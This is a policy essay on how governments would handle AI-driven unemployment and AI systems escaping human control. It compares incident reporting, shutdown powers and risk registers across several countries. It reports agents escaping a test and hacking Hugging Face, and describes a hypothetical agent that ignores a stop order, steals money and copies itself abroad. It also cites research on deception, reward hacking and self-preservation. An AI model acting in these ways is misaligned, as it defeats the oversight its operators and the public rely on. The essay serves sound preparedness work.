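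One of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. In a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the bill, cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Quarterly reports would be a very small response to unemployment that high.

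It may also be hard to tell which layoffs AI caused. If a company loses a customer, buys new software and dismisses forty people in the same month, it could attribute the layoffs to the lost customer or the software, and its managers may choose the explanation that investors prefer. It is even harder to count the people a company decided not to hire because of AI.

### The triggers in American law and in newer bills

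A 1970 US law, unrelated to AI, automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high enough. People there who have used up their ordinary benefit can then get up to 13 more weeks, or 20 in some states. Newer proposals would respond more directly to AI.

| Measure | What starts it | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits | High and rising unemployment in a state | Up to 13 or 20 more weeks of benefit | In force since 1970 |
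| Schatz proposal | National unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal agencies give priority to jobs | Announced February 2026 |
| Warner bill | No fixed level | Training and limited help for workers | Introduced July 2026 |
| Casar bill | National unemployment above 5% | Higher AI tax to pay for public jobs | Introduced August 2026 |
| New Jersey bill | A worker loses a job to AI | 26 more weeks of benefit | Proposed |

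The 1970 trigger for extra weeks of benefit suits a recession better than a permanent change. Under its basic rule, the share of insured workers claiming benefit must reach 5% and be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If AI pushed the share to 8% and it stayed there, the second condition would eventually fail and the extra weeks would stop, even though no jobs had come back. States can adopt other rules that avoid this. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues more broadly that unemployment insurance exists to replace income temporarily and was not designed for major structural changes in the labour market.

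In February 2026 Senator Brian Schatz was working on a bill that would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" above his 5.5% threshold. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), grant programmes, loan programmes and regulators would then have to prioritise employment in their decisions. The trigger is clear, but this general instruction leaves open what each agency would do. A second, more concrete bill of his would tax AI companies' revenues to pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and would subsidise state and local governments that hire displaced workers.

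New Jersey's proposal would help only people displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, so somebody would have to decide why each applicant lost a job. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), avoids that problem because workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or main cause. The Labor Department would instead use benefit claims, wage records, entry-level hiring and similar figures to decide whom to help first. This is a good list because it includes signs that appear before total employment falls.

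But Warner's bill does not set a level at which help must begin or increase. The fund could also spend only what Congress approved in spending bills, so a deadlocked Congress could leave it empty during a crisis. The bill does set deadlines for better data: an initial report within 90 days of becoming law, an interim report within 180 days and a plan for making the improvements within a year.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act has most of the parts of a contingency plan, including a trigger, a responsible body, powers and a source of money. It would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell (the small units of data that models process) or on their revenue from AI, whichever brings in more. The starting rates would be 2% for the token tax and 3% for the revenue tax while unemployment is 5% or lower, and both would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill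 would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The House has sent the bill to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

Casar's trigger would also respond to job losses that AI did not cause. If a banking crisis raised unemployment to 8%, AI companies would pay more tax. That may be unfair to the companies, but unemployed people would get help without anybody having to settle what caused the recession. The more serious weakness is that the national unemployment rate can hide heavy losses in one group. If recruitment of young office workers collapsed while hospitals and builders kept hiring, the rate might hardly move.

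The starting tax is also small compared with the problem. At 3%, it would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough for 50,000 public jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. Five per cent of American workers is about eight million people. The programme could employ only a small share of them unless the rate rose steeply or AI revenue became enormous. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope. They would rather reform taxes on capital in general, because they expect most of the gains from AI to go to capital.

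Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, proposing a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a share in the companies. Public ownership could bring in money even if wages, and the taxes on them, fell permanently. But share prices can fall sharply and dividends could take years to arrive, so the government would still need income support that starts as soon as people lose their jobs.

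## Do governments have plans for AI systems that escape human control?

No government appears to have published a plan specifying who would stop an AI system that escaped its operators, under what law and by what means. Such a system could do serious damage within hours, whereas a labour ministry would probably have months to respond to large job losses. China comes closest, with AI security incidents listed in its national emergency plan and published guidance on how to respond to them. The European Union and two American states require companies to report serious incidents, which is useful, but these requirements don't specify what officials should do after reading a report.

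Suppose something like the Valdia scenario happens in the real world. An AI agent at an American company ignores an order to stop. Copies of it are running in data centres in Virginia, Ireland, England, Guizhou and Sydney, which it rents with stolen money. Somebody has to notice, take charge, find the legal power to order a shutdown, reach the companies that own the computers, and warn the other governments.

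| Task | United States | European Union | Britain | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect it | Reporting laws in two states | Reporting duties for AI companies | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | Monitoring by companies, under official guidance | No AI reporting duty found |
| Take charge | No agreed lead | AI Office, for the largest models | New Cabinet committee, but no named lead for an incident | National emergency system | Cybersecurity minister, by default |
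| Order a shutdown | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Can order a model off the market | No specific power found | Can suspend public AI services | No specific power found |
| Reach the computing provider | No way to check what runs where | No emergency procedure found | Bill would cover data centres | No AI procedure found | Law does not clearly cover AI computing |

No published channel for warning other countries about an AI emergency was found in any of the five.

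### What governments did after two incidents in July 2026

Governments already have some experience with such incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted.

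Both July incidents were mild compared with what researchers fear. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, sort such events into three degrees. A deviation, which both incidents presumably were, causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and containing it may be very expensive. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

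The American response came mostly from Congress. On 23 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Members of Congress also demanded urgent action to find out what had happened, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

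A month earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a weakness in their safeguards. No comparable order against OpenAI appears in the public record, although its agents had attacked another company. Export controls would have been little use against agents that had escaped from OpenAI's own test.

In September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Britain's AI minister. She asked about reporting and voluntary commitments, what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, and how confident the government was in companies' pre-release tests (House of Commons). The prime minister spoke publicly about the subject on 30 November, three days after the AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

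### Detecting the incident

The public learned about the July attack after Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had hacked it. In the imagined incident, too, the first person to notice might be a clerk in Ireland tracing a stolen payment. A government would probably find out sooner if the developer had to report the escape.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
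| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| British cyber security bill | Essential services and data centres | 24 hours for a serious attack |

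*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Code with the two American laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives California's 15-day limit and New York's starting date. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show another way of meeting the AI Act's binding duties.

Under these rules, officials would get some information, but perhaps too late. In Europe, the agent's escape would probably count as a cybersecurity breach, which the company would have five days to report. In the better plan for Valdia, an agency took charge after six hours. California's law covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The imagined agent has so far only copied itself and stolen money, so a cautious company lawyer might decide to wait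 before reporting it.

A company also cannot report incidents it has not detected. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. Models may behave differently during tests, and people can modify a freely downloadable model without the developer knowing. After the July incidents, companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments, but *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

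Britain's AI Security Institute can test only the models that companies share with it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an American study, suggested ways to reduce this dependence. In its fictional scenario, a company's AI makes research ten times faster and then escapes control. Some employees are worried, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people who would understand such a call, regular government interviews with employees of leading AI companies, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear power stations. METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 somewhat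 resembled that of a resident inspector, but it was done under a private agreement.

China also relies on companies to monitor their own systems. Its guidelines for generative AI emergencies, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Providers of public chatbots must register their models and pass a safety assessment before release, but the assessment covers matters such as discrimination and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well.

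The EU's Code could give a much earlier warning. It requires developers to define risk levels based on what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will pass it. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, officials would have months to prepare. But companies have been surprised by their own models before, so the estimates are not enough on their own.

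### Declaring an emergency and deciding who leads

Once officials know about the agent, they have to decide whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no shared definition of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* used the term for cases with no clear way to regain control, while the EU's Code does not require that control be impossible to regain. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will produce false alarms and make people sceptical of real ones.

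A strict definition of loss of control is a poor trigger for government action, because officials would not act until they had no clear way to regain control.

The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, may cover too much. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). On a broad reading, that could include an ordinary bug in a trading program. The bill lets the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. An observable trigger would probably be better, such as an agent that keeps running after its operator has ordered it to stop.

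Several American bodies could claim to lead the response to an escaped AI system. The Commerce Department acted in June, the Pentagon is supposed to have a committee on AGI, and the Kill Switch Act would give the job to the Department of Homeland Security. A short passage on incident response in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the Commerce Department's standards institute to include AI in the standards and response frameworks that incident teams use, and calls for updates to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. These measures would help, but they improve existing cyber procedures and do not assign anyone to lead if an AI system escapes.

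The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with American and European officials on AI emergencies, finds no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and warns that "reporting is not response". In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI. They asked for a dedicated AI emergency unit, agreed triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between departments. A few of these ideas have since appeared in bills and plans, but we found no public document that combines them.

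Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 addresses the question more directly, committing the government to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns a minister and a national plan to each kind of hazard, but its list of hazards does not include AI. The closest listed hazard is a cyber incident, for which the cybersecurity minister leads the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

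Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that this is a poor fit. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system could guide somebody through making a biological weapon without affecting any of these. They want AI to be a separate category with its own plan, which the government would rehearse with AI companies and data centre operators.

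The argument is strongest for biological weapons and weaker for the imagined incident. An agent that steals money and runs on other people's computers resembles a hacker, and a cyber team would know how to isolate the machines. But the team would also need help from engineers who understand the model, and it should have their contact details before an incident happens.

Grundy and Sadler may slightly overstate China's preparations when they call it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. China's guidelines for generative AI describe four phases, from prevention and early warning to response and recovery, but they mostly advise companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, includes "prevent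 loss of control" among its principles but is not binding. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of these documents names an official who would take charge of an escaped AI system.

China does have a practical advantage, because the four phases come from an emergency law that officials already know from handling natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. The system assigns responsibilities and lets the government mobilise resources quickly, so China would probably have to improvise less than the others, provided somebody recognised the incident in time.

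In Britain, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in 2025 of future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords debated the warning on 8 January 2026 (Hansard (2026)). Lord Leong, replying for the government, said it was preparing for possible rapid AI progress. He described the AI Security Institute's tests and up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable, but did not mention an emergency plan. Later that month, a member of the Lords quoted the institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief).

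In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The committee could settle which department leads in an emergency, and a prime minister can make other departments cooperate. The announcement describes the committee's job as unlocking AI's opportunities while managing it safely, but does not specify who would lead in an incident.

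The EU's AI Office would be the natural contact for the developer, since it supervises the largest models. However, member states are responsible for their own civil emergencies, so the Irish government would have to deal with the data centre in Ireland. South Korea's AI Safety Institute is similarly limited. Under the country's AI Basic Act, it analyses risks, develops ways to evaluate AI and cooperates with other countries, but the Act does not make it an emergency service.

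### Finding the legal power to order a shutdown

The American company may cooperate without an order. A legal power becomes necessary if the company hesitates, perhaps because it believes it can fix the problem quietly or because a shutdown would cut off millions of customers.

The Kill Switch Act would create this power in the United States. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use this ability, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call reports that companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying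 an order.

The bill provides for a responsible body, a shutdown power and penalties, which is more than most governments have. Requiring companies to build the switch in advance is also sensible, because a legal order is useless if nobody can carry it out. But the order goes to the developer. In the imagined incident, the developer has already told the agent to stop, so fining it $20 million a day would not shut down a copy running in Sydney.

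The EU could order the model off the market, but that would do little to stop an agent that has rented its own computers, especially if the company had never offered the model in Europe. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a public service but do not cover systems that a laboratory uses only for research.

Britain and Australia appear to have no specific power to shut down an AI system. British ministers could perhaps use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws are not enough. They would have to show that the system met this test, and lawyers would have to draft the regulations while it was still running, which would be harder than drafting them now.

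### Reaching the computing provider

Whatever the law requires of developers, someone has to contact the data centres where the agent is running. Each operator must identify which customer is the agent, preserve evidence, and disconnect the agent without cutting off other customers in the same building, such as a hospital. The operator will also want to know that it is legally protected if it disconnects the wrong customer.

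According to The Future Society, no US agency can check where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The organization supports work on tracking chips and monitoring energy use. Somani and colleagues also recommended that governments track computing resources. Tracking could reveal unreleased products that companies do not want the government to know about, and smaller operators would find the paperwork burdensome. A list of large data centres with a duty officer for each would be far less intrusive and would probably be enough to start a response.

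In the British debate in January, Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Lord Leong did not answer him then, but promised to write to peers whose questions he had missed. The government has since said it will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security rules. This would give officials an established relationship with the operators, but the government's summary of the bill includes security and reporting duties and no power to disconnect an AI system.

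Australia has a critical infrastructure security law and forums where the government meets infrastructure owners. Open Forum's article says the law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, and recommends a review so that the largest providers clearly fall under the law's rules on information sharing and emergency assistance. It also lists actions that officials should agree on beforehand, including restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version and isolating the affected systems. For each action, officials would need to name who could authorise it and estimate which essential services it would interrupt.

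### How drastic a shutdown might have to be

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) describes responses to an AI system that escapes human control, ranging from closer monitoring of a single system to cutting the power supply. The paper assumes that an AI system depends on data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so a government can stop it by cutting off its access to them.

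Gruetzemacher separates two kinds of incident. In an accidental loss of control, neither the AI nor any person intends harm. For example, trading systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene. The right response is a circuit-breaker, an automatic halt with a quick reset, like the rules that suspend stock market trading after a sharp fall. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Governments then need a series of increasingly severe measures that someone with enough authority has approved in advance.

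| Severity | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Middle | National network divisions, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing |
| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

The imagined agent belongs in the right-hand column because it has ignored an order and hidden copies of itself abroad. After containing it, officials would therefore also have to find and remove every copy before reconnecting anything, or the agent could start again.

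The main difficulty is knowing which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. An agent that fails to stop because of a software fault may look much like one that is resisting. If officials treat a fault as an attack, they could cut off a city's internet needlessly. The reverse mistake would give a hostile system time to spread. A reasonable plan would start with measures that suit both kinds of incident, such as freezing the agent's accounts, and hold back severe measures until officials have better evidence.

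The severe measures would also do great harm. A long power cut would endanger people on life support and interrupt supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in reserves and backup power, partly because a leader who knows that hospitals can manage is more likely to order a shutdown when one is needed. The paper describes circuit-breakers as politically easy and possible now. That seems right for a switch in a single data centre, but less so for dividing national networks, which would take private companies years.

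The field is new, and the most relevant studies in Gruetzemacher's survey of earlier work date from the year or so before it. Boudreaux and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2025, argued that governments should urgently start planning their responses, and outlined the institutions they would need first. Vermeer, also at RAND, examined last resorts such as shutting down the internet. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have studied gaps in how the British government handles loss-of-control risks.

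### Warning other governments

Four other governments, including China's, need to know about the agent. Washington would have to explain what the agent can do without revealing how to build it, and convince Beijing that the agent had really escaped. If Beijing suspected an American cyberattack, the warning could make matters worse. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the United States set up fast communication channels for AI emergencies and support unofficial talks with other countries about which AI capabilities to prohibit.

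Burnham's proposal of 30 November 2026 is the most prominent recent attempt to get governments to cooperate. He told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a Manchester Compact with four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office sets out:

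1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail would help most in the imagined incident, particularly if governments also had to pass reports on to one another. The first is harder to deliver. The day before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (reported in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Their letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods (reported in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham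 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If nobody can guarantee the first half of the first guardrail, its second half, being able to step in, becomes more important.

The Compact is a proposal, and no other government was reported to have agreed to it at the time (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). The institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. This schedule would be quick for a global agreement, but it would still be slow given the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

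Britain may also put off its own legislation. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, because a British law could not bind an American laboratory and AI companies would prefer one set of rules. But an international agreement will not give a British minister the power to disconnect a data centre in England, and Parliament could grant that power without waiting for other countries.

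The government is acting faster on ordinary cyber defence. Its latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, has advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" in case of attacks. These measures would reduce the damage an escaped agent could do, whether or not they were intended to.

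### Is loss of control plausible enough to plan for?

A sceptical minister could reply that officials should not spend time on something that may never happen. The best support for this view is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. Three researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

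Six of the properties were "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), agency, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, persuasion, and self-preservation. The evidence on autonomous replication, which the imagined agent depends on, was "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The sample probably also favoured striking results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

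This is a fair criticism of people who describe loss of control as proven or imminent. It is a weaker argument against planning, because the ratings measure the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Uuk and colleagues say that weak plausibility does not justify inaction, since a loss of control could be irreversible. They recommend steady investment in better tests, without alarm and without taking money from risks with stronger evidence.

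The evidence is also old for this field, since it covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, a year before the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In that incident, agents got out of a test that a leading company had designed to contain them, which makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as artificial. The incident does not prove that an AI system could survive on its own for months or take over a power grid.

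Some preparation could be justified even if the risk is small. In a hypothetical example, an annual exercise and an up-to-date list of contacts cost £1 million a year and would reduce the damage from a £10 billion incident by a tenth, saving £1 billion. They would pay for themselves if the chance of such an incident were above one in a thousand each year. Even a minister who is doubtful about loss of control might accept that the chance is that high. The exercise would also help against human hackers who use AI.

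This reasoning does not support every precaution. A remote switch that can turn off power stations would be expensive, and hackers might learn to use it. A government could also abuse a broad power to shut down AI services, for instance to silence a critic before an election. Unlike naming a lead agency, measures like these need stronger evidence, a narrow legal test and review by a court.

Governments that wait for strong evidence of the most dangerous AI abilities may not get it until an accident happens. To show convincingly that an AI system can escape, copy itself and resist shutdown in the real world, researchers would have to let it try, and responsible researchers will not do that.

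## Why do official risk assessments often leave these scenarios out, and is that a mistake?

Officials often write an emergency plan for a danger only if it is on the national list of risks. In Britain, each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment has a lead department, whose minister must prepare for it. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat in charge of the assessment, called it "the starting point for all our preparedness activity" in evidence for *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee.

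The government publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. The 2025 edition had no entry for an AI system escaping control or for mass unemployment. Neither was among the additions ministers announced with the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Defence Online (2026) reported that those additions included cyber attacks on water supplies and police systems, and interference in elections and other democratic processes.

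### How a matrix can mislead

For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once officials have discarded the highly unlikely ones. It estimates the chance of that scenario within a set period and scores the harm from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of impact, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Officials then plot likelihood and harm on a five-by-five grid. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the lowest likelihood band is below 0.2% and the highest above 25%.

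The impact scale stops early. Its top band, "catastrophic", starts at just over 1,000 deaths, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Two invented risks show what this can do:

| | Winter storm | AI system sabotages power and water |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 30% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 | 500,000 |
| Impact score | 2 | 5 |
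| Likelihood score × impact score | 10 | 10 |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 6 | 2,500 |

Someone who ranked these risks by multiplying or adding their scores would call them equal, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 400. This happens because the scale is capped, which puts 1,100 deaths and 500,000 deaths in the same band. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee, Sam Hilton estimated that COVID-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same pattern.

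Officials know that the risk matrix is crude. In the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), they asked readers to focus on planning rather than on where each risk falls on the matrix. But a guide to the method from about the same time, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, recommends using the matrix to decide which risks are likely to need a specific plan and which can share a generic one. A risk's position can therefore affect whether it gets a detailed plan.

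### The time horizon and the likelihood floor

The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an early version of the British assessment with a 20-year horizon. By 2019 the horizon was five years, and that year officials cut it to two, according to Hilton. Hargreaves defended the change, saying officials could describe a risk in more detail over a shorter period. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

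The committee recommended a five-year horizon, plus a 15-year assessment for slow-moving, rare and especially serious risks. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed "with the spirit" of the committee's report. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister telling the Lords in January 2023 that the main focus was the next five years. The register now uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards but keeps a two-year one for malicious threats, which can change faster.

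It is unclear which period would apply to an AI system that resists its operators, since no person intends the attack. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, very capable AI would arrive within either period. The Forecasting Research Institute's slower forecast puts most of the probability after both periods end.

The guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published also generally required a risk to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could qualify without such an estimate if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. It is unclear whether the 1 in 100,000 minimum still applies.

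The probability floor is a weak reason to leave out loss of control, because an official would have to be extremely confident to put the chance below 1 in 100,000. The guide's rule that officials could set a risk aside when there was too little evidence to assess it probably matters more. Uuk and colleagues' review showed that the evidence on some of the relevant AI abilities is still poor. But such a rule lets officials treat a lack of knowledge about a danger much like evidence of safety.

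### AI as a "chronic" risk

The government gives a different reason for leaving loss of control out of the register. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include it. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament). He added that the technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (UK Parliament).

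The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The National Risk Register is for acute risks, which are discrete events that require a sudden emergency response.

The chronic label suits job losses, which would probably build up over months or years and which the Treasury and the benefits system would have to deal with. But an AI agent that copied itself to servers in four countries overnight would be an acute risk by the government's own definition.

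Officials who update the register must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make acute ones worse. This works well for cyber attacks, which already have entries and which AI can make faster and easier to launch, but less well for an escaped AI system, which has no entry. The technology department may have a good plan for an escape, but the local groups of police, councils and health services that prepare for emergencies work from the national assessment.

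### What other governments assess

Other countries' assessments have similar gaps. Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments in a 2023 *Risk Analysis* paper and found few, if any, global catastrophes in them. Kevin Kohler's review of nine, published shortly before, reached a similar conclusion. Norwegian officials, for example, mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global consequences. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact scales that reached roughly the level of COVID-19.

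Both reviews came out in early 2023, so they cannot show whether governments have added AI since then. They are more useful on method. When Boyd and Wilson varied the scenario, the time horizon and the value placed on future lives, the ranking of six invented risks changed in seven of eight analyses. If an official leaves out a risk because it ranks low, the ranking may be due to the time horizon someone chose.

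Boyd and Wilson praise the United States for its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess these risks and plan how to supply basic necessities after a catastrophe. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the government, followed in 2024 and included AI. But assessing a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, which compares Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States, found no unified American process for identifying new risks and connecting them to plans and budgets.

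Ireland has a similar problem. Its government consults the public and scans for new dangers, but the OECD found no regular exercises to test how it would respond to them. After a deadly crowd crush in Seoul in 2022, South Korea set up a centre to identify new risks. It also includes new hazards in national drills. Israel's cabinet approves a single risk assessment that binds every ministry, and officials hold regular exercises. The comparison covers new risks in general, so a country can do well in it without having a plan for AI.

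### A pandemic was on the register, and Britain was still unprepared

COVID-19 showed that listing a risk on the register can achieve little. For a decade, the British government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious security risks, and in 2019 an international index ranked the country second for health security. But officials had prepared mainly for influenza. In the 2017 register, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100.

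Civil servants told Hilton that these estimates had seemed reasonable at the time, although researchers had already published warnings that other kinds of pandemic could kill millions. The low estimate affected stockpiles and vaccine plans. The influenza strategy mentioned isolating sick people and possibly closing schools, but not lockdowns. Its worst case also seems to have depended partly on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for", which would mean that officials measured the danger partly by what hospitals could manage.

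Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Exercise Alice, held the same year, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. A participant in Cygnus told the Lords committee that Brexit had left little will to act on the exercise's lessons.

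The official COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic. In the foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, the minister responsible accepted that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been". The government has since begun to consider several scenarios when assessing a risk's impact.

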